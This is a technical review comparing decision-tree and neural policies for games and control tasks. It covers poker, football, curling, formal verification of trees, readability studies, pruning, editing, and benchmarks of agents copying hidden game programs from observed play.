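*Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of trees by training neural policies and boosted trees with the same reinforcement learning algorithms. Boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting the ones before it. The resulting policy isn't readable, but the comparison shows how well tree-like tests can represent a policy.

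In simulated football, both kinds of policy received the same 115 numbers, including the positions of the players and the ball. The boosted trees scored higher in most scenarios and about the same in the rest. Fuhrer and colleagues then changed the number of opponents. Boosted trees trained against eleven opponents still did well against ten, and those trained against ten could cope with eleven. The neural policies struggled in all these tests.

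This counts in favour of trees, since the features and the reward were the same. One likely reason is that a tree responds to extreme inputs in a limited way. A test for whether a defender is more than 5 metres away gives the same result at 20 metres and at 200. A network multiplies the distance by its weights, so an unusual input can produce a very unusual output.

The advantage disappeared when the features were poor. On Atari games, both kinds of policy received the 128 raw bytes of the console's memory, and the boosted trees did worse than the networks on most games. A single byte often means little without the others, and each test in a tree uses only one byte. The boosted trees did much better than the networks in MiniGrid puzzles, but the two received differently encoded inputs, which may explain part of the gap.

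### Poker players with the same hand-built features

A poker experiment published in 2022 gave the same features to readable trees and a neural network. The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players bet over four rounds, each with two private cards and up to five shared ones.

The main feature was equity, the probability that a hand will beat a random opposing hand plus half the probability of a tie. A pair of kings has an equity of 82.5% before any public cards appear. Other features described how the equity might change in later rounds, and four numbers recorded how much the opponent had bet in each round. There were 35 features in total before the first public cards appeared.

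The researchers first computed a strong strategy with counterfactual regret minimisation, a self-play method that raises the probability of actions that would have earned the player more. They then trained four kinds of model to copy it. Two were single decision trees with up to 15 tests on any path: CART, which picks one test at a time, and optimal classification trees, which choose all the tests together, so the choice of an early test can depend on the later ones. The other two were boosted trees and a neural network with seven hidden layers of 512 units.

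Each model played 150,000 hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program. The results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets.

| Player | Result against Slumbot | Result against the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | +18.4 ± 4.0 | |
| Boosted trees | +16.1 ± 3.5 | −2.3 ± 1.5 |
| Optimal classification tree | +9.8 ± 4.0 | −6.4 ± 2.0 |
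| CART tree | −8.9 ± 4.5 | −21.0 ± 3.5 |

The neural network, the boosted trees and the optimal trees all beat Slumbot. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) reports that Slumbot lost to the winner of that year's computer poker competition by about 12 of the same units. The 8.6-unit gap between the optimal tree and the network is therefore meaningful in a contest between strong programs. The dollar winnings the researchers report are about 2.7 times larger than their table implies, so the order of the players is more reliable than the exact margins.

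How the researchers trained the tree mattered more than whether they used a tree. Switching from CART to the optimal tree, with the same features and depth limit, gained 18.7 units, and switching from the optimal tree to the network gained another 8.6. Comparing CART and the network alone would have made the disadvantage of using a tree look about three times as large.

The experiment doesn't show how much the hand-built features helped, because it didn't include the same models trained without them. But it suggests that trees depend more on careful feature design than neural networks do. When the researchers added more detail about the betting, the network improved very slightly and the other models got worse.

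### Who pays for the knowledge?

No experiment here tests both kinds of policy with and without each kind of knowledge, so we can't measure how much of the advantage comes from each source. In racing and Karel, knowledge and incentives seem to explain most of the advantage that earlier papers credited to programs. The copied racing programs crashed as often as their neural teachers, and neural policies generalised after fairly small changes to their rewards or inputs. The football results suggest that trees themselves can also add some robustness when the features are good. In poker, where both policies had good features, the network was better.

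None of these projects reports how many hours of expert work went into its knowledge, but the amounts clearly differed. The racing controllers were simple and standard. In the cart-pole test mentioned earlier, the controller came from a model whose masses and lengths were wrong by about 60%, and it still improved neural training. Someone who knows control engineering can supply that kind of knowledge with little work.

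The poker features took much more work. The researchers tried various representations before settling on one. They also studied professional players and earlier prize-winning programs to choose a short list of bets from more than 10,000 possible ones. The self-play then ran for about a month.

Neural policies need this human work too. Someone had to notice that the racing reward encouraged speeding and that the Karel network received too much information. In a more recent poker experiment, human experts wrote a library of rules for language models to consult. With the library, the models lost 49–61% less to a strong benchmark program than with ordinary prompts, but the rules weren't a strong strategy on their own.

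## Where do rules fail, and can the failures be found in advance?

Built-in knowledge covers the situations its author thought of. A common warning about trees is that in other situations, a rule can give a bad move or no move at all. At least four kinds of error occur in these edge cases, and some are much easier to find in advance than others.

### Four kinds of edge-case error

A program written in ordinary code may have no rule for a situation, because a loop can finish or a series of if-tests can fail without reaching an instruction to act. A plain decision tree can't have this fault, because every path ends in an action, even if it is a poor one.

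Rules can also fail because they are in the wrong order. The first curling tree from Lin and colleagues tries the starting positions one by one and takes the first clear shot, so it can aim at a stone far from the target even when it could hit a closer one. If a stone 9 units from the target has a clear path from the first position, and a stone 1 unit from the target has a clear path only from the second, the program hits the distant stone. Sorting the stones by danger wouldn't fix this, because the program would still try every stone from the first position before moving to the second. It needs to pick the stone first and then the starting position.

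A rule with a threshold can choose a different action after a tiny change in the game state. The third curling tree throws to the centre if every opposing stone is more than a set distance from the centre. If that distance were 5 units, the tree would make this throw when the nearest opposing stone was at 5.01 but not at 4.99. The switch does little harm if both moves are about equally good near the threshold, but it can be harmful if one is much worse, especially as the program estimates the stones' positions from a coarse image and may be slightly wrong.

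Finally, a new rule can break a case that used to work. Suppose someone fixes the jittering paddle from the first section by adding a test at the top of the tree that keeps the paddle still whenever the gap is between −2 and 2. This stops the jitter, but the paddle now also stays still when the ball is moving away at about the paddle's height, instead of returning to the middle. Rerunning saved positions after every change catches many such errors, but only in those positions.

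### Can the first curling tree run out of moves?

The missing throw in the first curling tree's code, mentioned earlier, is an error of the "no rule" kind. In outline, the code works like this:

```
if there are no opposing stones on the ice:
    from each position for throwing to the centre:
        if the path is clear: throw, and stop
    throw from the first position anyway
else:
    from each starting position:
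        for each opposing stone:
            if the path is clear: hit it, and stop
    for each of our own stones:
        protect it
```

The bottom branch, unlike the top one, does not end with a default throw. If every shot at an opposing stone is blocked and the program has no stones of its own on the ice, the last loop runs zero times and the function ends without choosing a throw.

Part of that situation is common. Each program throws second in one of the two games in a match, so on its first turn in that game it normally faces one opposing stone and has none of its own.

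The other half is harder to reach. When the policy has no stones of its own on the ice, only other opposing stones can block its shot at an opposing stone. A blocking stone must be closer to the thrower than the stone it blocks, so the closest opposing stone always has a clear path. If the helper function that checks the path looks only for stones in a straight line, the gap can never cause a missed turn.

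The helper might also reject shots that pass too close to a wall, or leave such a wide safety margin that it treats two stones lying side by side as blocking each other. The side-by-side case also requires the program's earlier stones to be missing from its list, perhaps because they have bounced out of the area it can see. Lin and colleagues don't print the helper or the code that carries out the throw, and that code might have its own default. Wang and colleagues describe the turn-based format but not what happens when a player chooses no throw. The missing default is therefore a real flaw in the function, but there is no evidence that it ever caused a loss.

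The obvious repair, adding "throw to the centre" as a last line, could cause a new error. The loop above it has no instruction to stop, so the new line would also run after the program had chosen to protect a stone, and might override that choice. The default should run only when there are no stones to protect. The missing stop instruction may also be a fault in itself, because with three stones on the ice the program calls the protecting routine three times for a single throw.

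The third tree may have lost a default that the first one had. If the centre is crowded and there are no opposing stones to hit, the printed part of the third tree's code makes no throw, because it lacks the first tree's instruction to throw anyway. A later part of the function may cover this case.

The neural testers in the curling project could find flaws only in positions that came up in their games. A flaw that appears only with an unusual arrangement of stones could go undetected for thousands of games.

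### Checking every state at once

Formal verification tries to prove that a policy has some property in every possible state, instead of testing a sample. Trees suit this well because each leaf corresponds to a region with simple boundaries. The invented paddle tree has four:

| Region | Action |
|---|---|
| ball speed > 0, gap > 0 | UP |
| ball speed > 0, gap ≤ 0 | DOWN |
| ball speed ≤ 0, paddle height > 50 | DOWN |
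| ball speed ≤ 0, paddle height ≤ 50 | UP |

Suppose we want to prove that the paddle always moves up when the ball is approaching and more than 5 units above it. A solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a set of conditions, searches for a violation, which is a state where the speed is above 0, the gap is above 5 and the action is DOWN. The policy chooses DOWN in only two regions. One requires a gap of 0 or less, and the other requires a speed of 0 or less. Both contradict the conditions, so no violation exists and the property holds in all of the infinitely many states.

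We can also use the solver to find the jitter without playing a game. If we ask whether the paddle stays still when an approaching ball is exactly level with it, the solver immediately returns a counterexample, such as speed 1 and gap 0, where the action is DOWN.

The same regions determine how much a state can change before the action changes. In the state from the first section, the speed is 3, the gap is 30 and the paddle height is 40. If the three features can change independently, the gap must fall by 30 to reach the first DOWN region, while the speed must fall by 3 and the height must rise by just over 10 to reach the other. The action therefore stays UP as long as no feature changes by more than 10.

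Bastani and colleagues ran this kind of robustness check on VIPER's 769-node tree for Atari Pong. At five randomly chosen states, they found that the inputs could change by 0.5 to 2.8 before the action changed. Each check took just under 2.9 seconds. They couldn't prove that the tree always wins, because they had no equations for how Atari Pong works. Robustness also doesn't guarantee good play, since a policy that always moves up is perfectly robust.

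Verma and colleagues checked the racing program from the previous section for smoothness. The program's output jumps when the car crosses its distance threshold, from about −0.04 to 0.18 in the earlier example. They proved that if the last six engine-speed readings are almost constant, with changes adding up to less than 0.003, the acceleration changes by less than 0.63 from one step to the next. The Z3 solver took 0.49 seconds. The limit is loose, at nearly three times the jump in the example. It also doesn't rule out crashes, since a car can crash while accelerating smoothly.

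### Adding the game to the proof

Checking decisions one at a time does not find failures that build up over several moves. The bouncing shot in the section on unfamiliar opponents beats the paddle tree even though the tree always moves towards the ball. To find that shot, the solver also needs equations for how the ball and paddle move, so that it can link each state to the next and search for a sequence that ends in a miss.

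Bastani and colleagues did this for a toy version of Pong with a paddle at the bottom and a wall in place of the opponent. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle is 8 units long, and the ball bounces without losing speed. They set out to prove that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The argument then repeats, so a proof about 40 steps covers a game of any length. The 40-step limit depends on the assumption that the ball's vertical speed is always at least 1, because a slower ball could take longer to return.

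The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in testing, but Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs that each worked alone. One added a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in the problem region. The other lengthened the paddle by one unit, which changes the game rather than the policy. After each repair, they ran the check again and proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

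The neural teacher didn't fail on that particular ball. Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it failed on others.

A cart-pole policy has been proved to keep the pole up for the first ten steps if the cart and pole start almost at rest and upright. The proof took 1.5 seconds, but it covers only ten of the game's 200 steps and replaces the true physics with a linear approximation, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

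Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles back to the balanced position after a small disturbance. The original tree and its neural teacher both had perfect scores, which only require keeping the pole from falling, but neither was stable. They then trained another tree to copy a standard engineering controller and proved that it was stable close to the balanced position, again using an approximation of the physics.

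### What happened after step ten

A 200-step check found failures that the ten-step proof could not have caught. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained new cart-pole trees with VIPER and SYMPOL and picked three from each method with nearly perfect scores. All six passed the ten-step check, but none could be proved safe for 200 steps, and for one the proof stopped at step 27.

Their method follows a whole set of states through the game. For example, suppose a cart on a line starts somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and moves one unit left if its position is above 0 and one unit right otherwise. The policy's threshold splits the starting range in two. The half from −0.5 to 0 moves to between 0.5 and 1, and the other half moves to between −1 and −0.5. On the next step, both halves return to where they began. Two steps of calculation therefore prove that the cart never goes beyond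 −1 or 1 from any of these starting positions, however long it runs.

In cart-pole, each piece is a four-dimensional box instead of a stretch of line. The tree's thresholds cut the boxes exactly, but the physics turns a box into a slightly different shape, which the method encloses in a new box. A "safe" verdict is still a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm because the new box may include states that the real system can't reach.

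For two of the VIPER trees, König and colleagues confirmed the failures by finding actual games in which the pole fell or the cart left its track before step 200. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 random games has about a one in 8,300 chance of finding a failure.

Such a tree might be good enough for a task with random starts. Rare failures matter more against an opponent, because an opponent who knows about a losing position can try to steer the game towards it.

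### Using counterexamples to repair a tree

Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by hand. VESPA automates the repair by training the tree on the situations that led to failure. In cart-pole, starting from a failed state would be useless because the pole has already fallen, so VESPA starts half of the new training games ten steps before a failure. It then verifies the new tree and repeats the process.

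König and colleagues compared this with the same loop using only ordinary starting positions. In cart-pole, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 with counterexamples and 85.2 without. The first two rounds with counterexamples achieved as much as ten rounds without them.

Retraining with counterexamples made the trees provably safer over a short period, but their average score on the full task fell from 496 out of 500 to 423, compared with 477 for the trees retrained without counterexamples. The score probably fell because the new training games stopped at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps.

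Results were better on mountain car. None of the 12 original trees could be proved to reach the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. After up to five rounds of further training with counterexamples, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that could be proved to do so, and the average score rose from 84 to 92. But 46 of 60 runs without counterexamples also succeeded, so most of the improvement came from the further training and from keeping only trees that passed more of the check.

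### Neural policies are easier to check than they were

In 2018, trees looked far easier to verify than neural networks. Bastani and colleagues checked the robustness of a tree policy and a neural policy for Atari Pong at the same five states. The tree's check took under three seconds at each state and gave a more precise answer. The network's check, run with a tool called Reluplex, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds at four states and was unfinished after an hour at the fifth. The tree wasn't trained to imitate this network, though, so the two policies may also have differed in how hard their decisions were to check.

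Tools have improved since then. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe checks on single decisions as the most mature kind. A typical check tests whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead could ever choose to drive forward if its sensor readings are slightly wrong.

Many of these tools calculate a range for each unit in the network instead of following exact values. This is fast, but the ranges can be too wide. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but treating the two ranges separately gives a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x at 0.5 and checking each half narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. More splits narrow it further, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

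Newer tools combine better estimates with better splitting, and some can also map the region of inputs where a network chooses an unsafe action. For a cart-pole network, one method in the survey found 75.5% of that region in 32 seconds without error, and another that allows a small error found 76.5% in 2 seconds. For a lunar lander network, the two methods took 85 and 12 seconds. An exact map still takes a lot of computation. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, it took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method found 90.8% of the region in 13 seconds.

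None of those times can be compared directly with the results for the long cart-pole proofs for trees. Proofs over many steps remain hard for networks because the estimates become looser as the number of steps grows. Marzari and colleagues note that the field has no standard benchmarks for such proofs. Trees avoid one source of difficulty because their thresholds divide a box of states into smaller boxes with one action each, whereas a network's decision boundaries can run at any angle. König and colleagues' mountain-car proofs cover every starting position, while two earlier proofs for the task, one for trees and one for neural policies, covered only 15–30% of them.

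Researchers can also repair neural policies with counterexamples, or add a shield, which is a separate set of rules that blocks unsafe actions during play. The hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early worked much like a shield, but had no proof of safety. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) proposes another option for agents that communicate, which is to distil the network into a tree and verify the tree. A proof about the tree applies to the network only where the two choose the same actions, so it is safest to use the tree itself.

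### Large trees, loops and opponents

Even for trees, proofs over many steps soon require a lot of computation. The four-leaf paddle tree has about a million possible sequences of leaves over ten steps. A 769-node tree has 385 leaves, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ sequences over the same number of steps. Most of these can't happen, and a good method discards them early and removes duplicates, but the memory needed still grows. In VESPA's cart-pole experiments, 40 of the 48 runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory, and it proved no tree safe for all 200 steps.

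Loops make programs harder to check than trees, although short loops are manageable. The curling program examines at most four opposing stones from a fixed list of starting positions, so a checker can write out every pass as ordinary if-tests. Breadth-first search is harder to check because the number of passes depends on the maze. A proof then needs a statement that remains true after every pass, and a person often has to supply it. Memory also makes both programs and networks harder to check, because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what came before.

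The curling gap also shows why a checker must account for what helper functions do. If it assumes that the path check can return either "clear" or "blocked" on any call, it will report that the program can run out of moves. It needs the helper's code and the geometry of the stones to determine whether that can actually happen.

None of the multi-step proofs above includes an opponent. Toy Pong has a wall in place of one, and cart-pole and mountain car are single-player. A proof against one known opponent is possible in principle, but it wouldn't hold against others. A proof against every opponent must cover every legal move. Against a fixed tree, if a curling opponent had just 100 possible throws on each of its four turns, there would be 100 million sequences to check, and real throws can vary continuously. Marzari and colleagues list strategic opponents as an unsolved problem for neural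 policies too.

More modest properties are feasible to prove for both kinds of policy. A curling team could try to prove that its program always chooses a legal throw, or never aims at its own winning stone. These checks need a list of possible positions but no prediction of the opponent's next move. They would catch a missing default, but not a plan that a clever opponent can beat.

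## Can people read a tree policy, and can opponents use it too?

A solver can check a policy that nobody understands, but many people also prefer trees because a person can read them. Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand what a policy will do, either in one particular state or in general after reading the whole policy. A tree can make it easy to work out the action in one state but very hard to know how the policy behaves overall.

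### One decision or the whole policy

In a full tree, each extra level adds one test to a decision but doubles the number of leaves.

| Depth | Tests for one decision | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 16 | 65,536 |

Printed with one node per line and 50 lines per page, the tree of depth ten would fill 41 pages.

The tree's shape also affects how easy it is to read. A tree with 64 leaves can be balanced, with six tests on every path. It can also be a decision list, a chain in which each test leads either to an action or to the next test, and reaching the end takes 63 tests. A list may still be pleasant to read, because it runs from top to bottom like a set of priorities, but the 40th rule applies only if the first 39 tests have all failed.

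A reader can also know a tree's action in every state and still not know how a game will go. The invented paddle tree has only four leaves, but few readers would guess from them that a bouncing shot beats it.

### What happened when people tried

Silva and colleagues ran an online study with 15 participants, using policies for the cart-pole balancing task. Each participant received a hardened tree, a decision list and a simplified neural network. For each policy, participants worked out which action it would take in five sample states, then rated how usable and understandable it was.

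Participants rated the tree and the list well above the network and finished the five states faster with them. Differences this large would occur in fewer than one study in 10,000 if the type of policy made no difference.

The network was much simpler than a real neural policy. The researchers had reduced each weight to one of two values and removed the non-linear functions between layers, which left one linear formula per action. Participants saw the full network afterwards and consistently said they would have abandoned the task if given it. So the study probably understates how much easier a small tree is to follow than a working network.

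It tested only single decisions, though, so participants didn't have to describe the policy's general behavior or find a fault in it. The main results also cover ratings and times but not how many of the predicted actions were correct, so quick answers don't necessarily show understanding.

For the INTERPRETER project, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to judge Pong policies from four methods designed to produce readable policies. The practitioners rated how well they could tell which features mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it chose the right action for the right reasons. INTERPRETER's tree programs were rated highest on all three. These are specialists' opinions about one simple game, so they are weak evidence of whether a games designer or a referee could use such a program.

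### Measuring readability without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often count nodes instead. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes two automatic measures. It uses the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the size of the policy's code in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

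A software library can hide thousands of multiplications behind a single command, so they first rewrote every policy as plain Python with each calculation spelled out. One example is for the mountain car task. The policy calculates three scores from the car's position x and velocity v:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

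The policy then takes the action with the highest score. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. If the velocity is −0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. Around this position, the policy roughly pushes the way the car is already moving, which builds up speed. The code is a few lines long, but a reader has to try some numbers to discover this. A tree could represent the same rule with one test of whether the velocity is above 0.

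The researchers distilled about 40,000 small policies for 16 tasks. The policies were linear formulas like the one above, ordinary trees, trees whose tests combine features, and small neural networks. Trees were easier to read than networks when measured by running time, but a network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by code size. The two measures can disagree because the computer skips most of a tree when it chooses an action, but a person reading the whole policy has to read every branch.

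The kind of policy that best balanced reward and readability depended on the task. It was a small network for lunar lander and a tree for Pong. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 features, so policies of these kinds may not be able to play it well and still be readable.

Running time and file size are crude measures of how easily a person can understand a policy. A computer evaluates "ball_speed > 0" and "x17 > 0" equally fast, but only the first tells a reader what is being tested. Kohler and colleagues point out that their measures agree with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models built from formulas. This agreement supports using the measures to compare broad types of policy, but not to decide which of two trees a person would find clearer.

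### Can a language model explain the program?

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, used language models to test how readable programs are. One model explained a program in plain English, without programming jargon. A second tried to rebuild the program from the explanation alone, and a third checked that the explanation didn't contain code. If the rebuilt program behaved like the original, the explanation must have captured the essentials of the program.

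They used GPT-4 and programs for MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which players collect resources, train units and fight. Twenty of the programs came from the self-play method of Moraes and colleagues. The second model made five attempts for each program, and the researchers kept the best. They then padded the original programs with lines that had no effect on play and repeated the test. The last column shows how closely a random program from the same collection matched the original.

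| | No padding | 10 useless lines | 23 useless lines | Random program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action | 94% | 87% | 73% | 73% |
| Same match result | 84% | 71% | 49% | 62% |

The rebuilt programs were close to the originals when the code was clean, but no closer than a program picked at random when it contained 23 useless lines. Those lines didn't change how the programs played, so a policy's readability depends on how it is written as well as on what it does.

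Results were better for ten policies written by people. The rebuilt versions chose the same action as the originals 98% of the time without padding and 85% of the time with 71 useless lines added. These policies were in Java, which GPT-4 had surely seen far more of than the special-purpose language of the other programs, so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may contain more knowledge about strategy games than the people who need the explanation have. It could also fail on a language that a human expert reads easily. The score also depends on which model is used. A newer model might succeed despite padding that would still confuse a person, and the score would then no longer reflect human readability.

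### Cutting a tree down to a readable size

Distilled trees often contain many unnecessary branches. Ringer and Tokic allowed theirs up to 1,024 leaves and found that even the tree for cart-pole grew far larger than it needed to be. They then tried three pruning methods, and after each one merged neighbouring leaves that had the same action.

The simplest way to prune a tree is to cut off everything below a chosen depth. Another way is to replace a branch with a leaf when nearly all the training examples that reach it have the same action. This second method measures how mixed the actions are as one minus the sum of their squared shares, and removes branches with low values. If 90% of the examples are labeled LEFT and 10% RIGHT, the value is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, while an even split gives 0.5.

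The most successful pruning method runs the policy, counts the visits to each node and removes a batch of the least-visited ones. It then plays more games to check the reward. If the reward has fallen too far, it splits the batch in half and tries again, until it has isolated the nodes that the policy needs.

This method reduced the cart-pole tree to six leaves without losing performance. The results for the version of lunar lander with continuous engine control were less tidy:

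| Leaves | Reward | Share of the neural teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

The 32-leaf tree kept 87% of the original tree's reward with 97% fewer leaves, and a person could realistically study 32 leaves. It also scored higher than the 126-leaf tree, but the standard deviations range from about 90 to 160 points, so the order of the smaller trees may be due to chance. On most tasks, the reward dropped sharply once the tree was cut below a certain size.

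Pruning occasionally improved the reward, for example in acrobot, where a policy swings up a two-part arm. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the removed branches had fitted chance patterns in the teacher's data. They didn't test the pruned trees with people, and they acknowledge that a larger tree with clear features could be easier to read than a smaller one with unclear features.

Pruning by visits could be riskier in a competitive game. All of their tasks were single-player, where a rarely visited branch contributes little to the average reward. An opponent can deliberately steer the game towards rare positions, so anyone pruning a competitive policy this way would need to count visits and measure reward against opponents that try to do that.

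### Fixing a policy by editing it

A readable program can be changed by hand, without retraining. Kohler and colleagues demonstrated this with three edits to INTERPRETER's programs.

In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers by bringing them to the surface. The game rewards shooting enemies but gives nothing for each rescued diver, so the neural teacher and the tree both neglected the rescues. The researchers added one line at the top of the 32-node program to send the submarine up whenever a diver's horizontal coordinate is above 0. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

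One of the Pong program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle, a shortcut that fails when the opponent stands still. The researchers replaced it with the height of the ball. The edited program played the normal game as well as before and no longer got worse against the motionless opponent. An earlier project had dealt with the same problem by hiding the opponent and training a new neural policy.

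Tennis was too hard for a single tree of up to 64 nodes. The researchers noticed that the neural teacher used a different strategy on each side of the net, so they distilled a separate 32-node program for each side and added a test to choose between them. The combined program did better than one 64-node tree and was almost the same size.

These edits depend on readability to different degrees. The Seaquest line overrides whatever comes after it, so it would work just as well in front of a neural policy, much like the rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. Only the Pong edit required finding and changing a particular test inside the policy. Researchers already knew about the faults in Seaquest and Pong, so the edits show that a readable policy is easier to repair, but not that people would have found the faults by reading it.

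### Does a distilled tree explain the network?

When a distilled tree plays the game itself, its rules are an exact explanation of its moves, however badly it copied its neural teacher. If the network plays and the tree is used only to explain it, the tree is a reliable guide only where the two would choose the same action.

Two policies can earn equal rewards with different movements, so similar rewards don't show that a tree acts like its teacher. In Ringer and Tokic's tests, the tree and its teacher both scored 355 with a simulated swimming robot, but they may have moved it differently. In the ordinary version of lunar lander, the tree scored 233 and its teacher scored 149, so they can't have been playing the same way. The comparison doesn't include how often their actions matched, which would measure the similarity directly.

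A tree can match its network on most moves and still differ from it at least once in almost every game. If they agree on 95% of moves and disagreements occur at random, the chance that they agree on every move of a 100-move game is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The few moves where they differ might also decide the game.

A tree can also choose the same actions as a network for different reasons. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle tracks the ball, so a tree that follows the ball could agree nearly all the time with a network that follows the opponent's paddle. A person reading the tree would wrongly conclude that the network follows the ball. To detect the difference, someone would have to test both policies in games where the opponent's paddle doesn't track the ball.

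In INTERPRETER's crop-fertiliser experiment, a tree program copied a human expert's rule for maize and matched its actions 100% of the time. The expert's rule gives 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The tree gets the same results from tests such as whether the nitrogen value minus the number of days is below −39.5. An agricultural expert confirmed that the tree's important features made sense, but nobody would describe the original rule that way, so the tree is only a rough guide to the reasoning behind it.

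### Copying a policy by watching it play

If a person can read a policy's code, an opponent who gets hold of it can read it too. Keeping the code secret is the obvious defence, but opponents can still learn something about the policy's rules from every game it plays.

In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) tested how much coding agents can learn this way. They hid 75 programs that language models had written for five games, including poker and BattleSnake, in which snakes on a grid compete for food. An agent had five rounds to write a copy of each program. In each round, it saw games between the hidden program and 20 opponents. It could also write up to five opponents of its own to provoke revealing behavior.

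For example, GPT-5 identified a case where one hidden snake had gone up when a simple food-chasing rule would have gone left. It then searched for positions in which both moves brought the snake closer to food. It inferred that the program ruled out unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and broke ties by moving vertically.

The researchers ran the copy in states from the hidden program's games and measured how far apart the two actions were. In BattleSnake, the distance is 0 for the same direction and 1 for any other. In poker, it depends on the size of the bet. For two actions that aren't folds, with a stack of S chips, it is the difference between the two values of

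log(1 + chips bet) / log(1 + S).

With 1,000 chips, betting 90 instead of 100 gives a distance of about 0.015, while folding instead of betting gives 1. The copy's overall score is how much it reduces the average distance compared with a simple starting program. If the starting program's average distance is 0.60 and the copy's is 0.17, the reduction is 72%.

Twelve coding agents with the same basic tools removed between 34% and 72% of the distance on average. GPT-5 did best, but its BattleSnake copies still chose a different direction from the original on 15% of moves. GPT-5.5 reached 83% with better tools and more time to reason. Perfect copies were rare, and no agent in the main comparison made more than seven near-perfect copies out of 75.

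The models' success in copying a program came mostly from watching it play. Writing special opponents helped in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but the average gain was small. Playing strength had little relation to how hard a program was to copy (the correlation was 0.10), so being strong doesn't reliably keep a program's rules hidden.

### Does hiding the code protect it?

Rahmani and colleagues then tested whether the copies were good enough to help an opponent win. Five language models wrote programs to play against 20 fixed programs in four of the games. The model had either the rules of the game alone, the rules and the code recovered from the target's behavior, or the rules and the target's actual code. Each match-up lasted five rounds of 30 games, and the model could revise its program after each round.

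For all five models, average win rates were lowest without any code, higher with the recovered code and highest with the actual code. Keeping the code secret therefore gave some protection, but an opponent could overcome part of it by studying past games.

Seeing the code made the least difference for GPT-5, the strongest challenger. It did nearly as well without the code because it could improve its program from the results of each round, so its early advantage from seeing the code shrank towards zero. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast improved little from play alone, so the code kept helping them through all five rounds.

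Across the individual matchups, challengers with low win rates without code tended to gain more from having it. The correlations ranged from −0.41 to −0.81 for the actual code and from −0.43 to −0.66 for the recovered code. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact. A challenger that already wins 90% of its games can gain at most 10 percentage points, and one that was unlucky without code will seem to improve when its luck returns to normal. The round-by-round results are better evidence that weaker models depend more on seeing the code.

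The researchers used the five targets in each game that the agents had copied most accurately, so recovered code would probably help less against other programs. But they also told the challengers to write robust programs instead of fragile tricks aimed at the exact code. An opponent with the actual code and no such instruction might do better.

All the targets were programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a neural policy would be harder to copy. But an attacker doesn't need to understand a policy to beat it. The neural testers in the curling project learned to beat trees without reading them, and the attackers that beat KataGo did so without interpreting its weights. They needed an opponent that didn't change and that they could play as often as they liked. Limiting the number of practice games may therefore protect a policy more than making it unreadable would.

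Keeping a policy secret also helps only if it has weaknesses that opponents could exploit. A player who chooses rock, paper or scissors with equal probability can publish that rule and lose nothing on average, as long as the random draws stay secret.

### When it helps to be read

A readable policy can also be an advantage when both players could gain by cooperating. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each.

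The outcome can change if each player submits a program that can read the other's code. In 2004, Tennenholtz called a stable outcome of such a game a program equilibrium. For example, a program can cooperate if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

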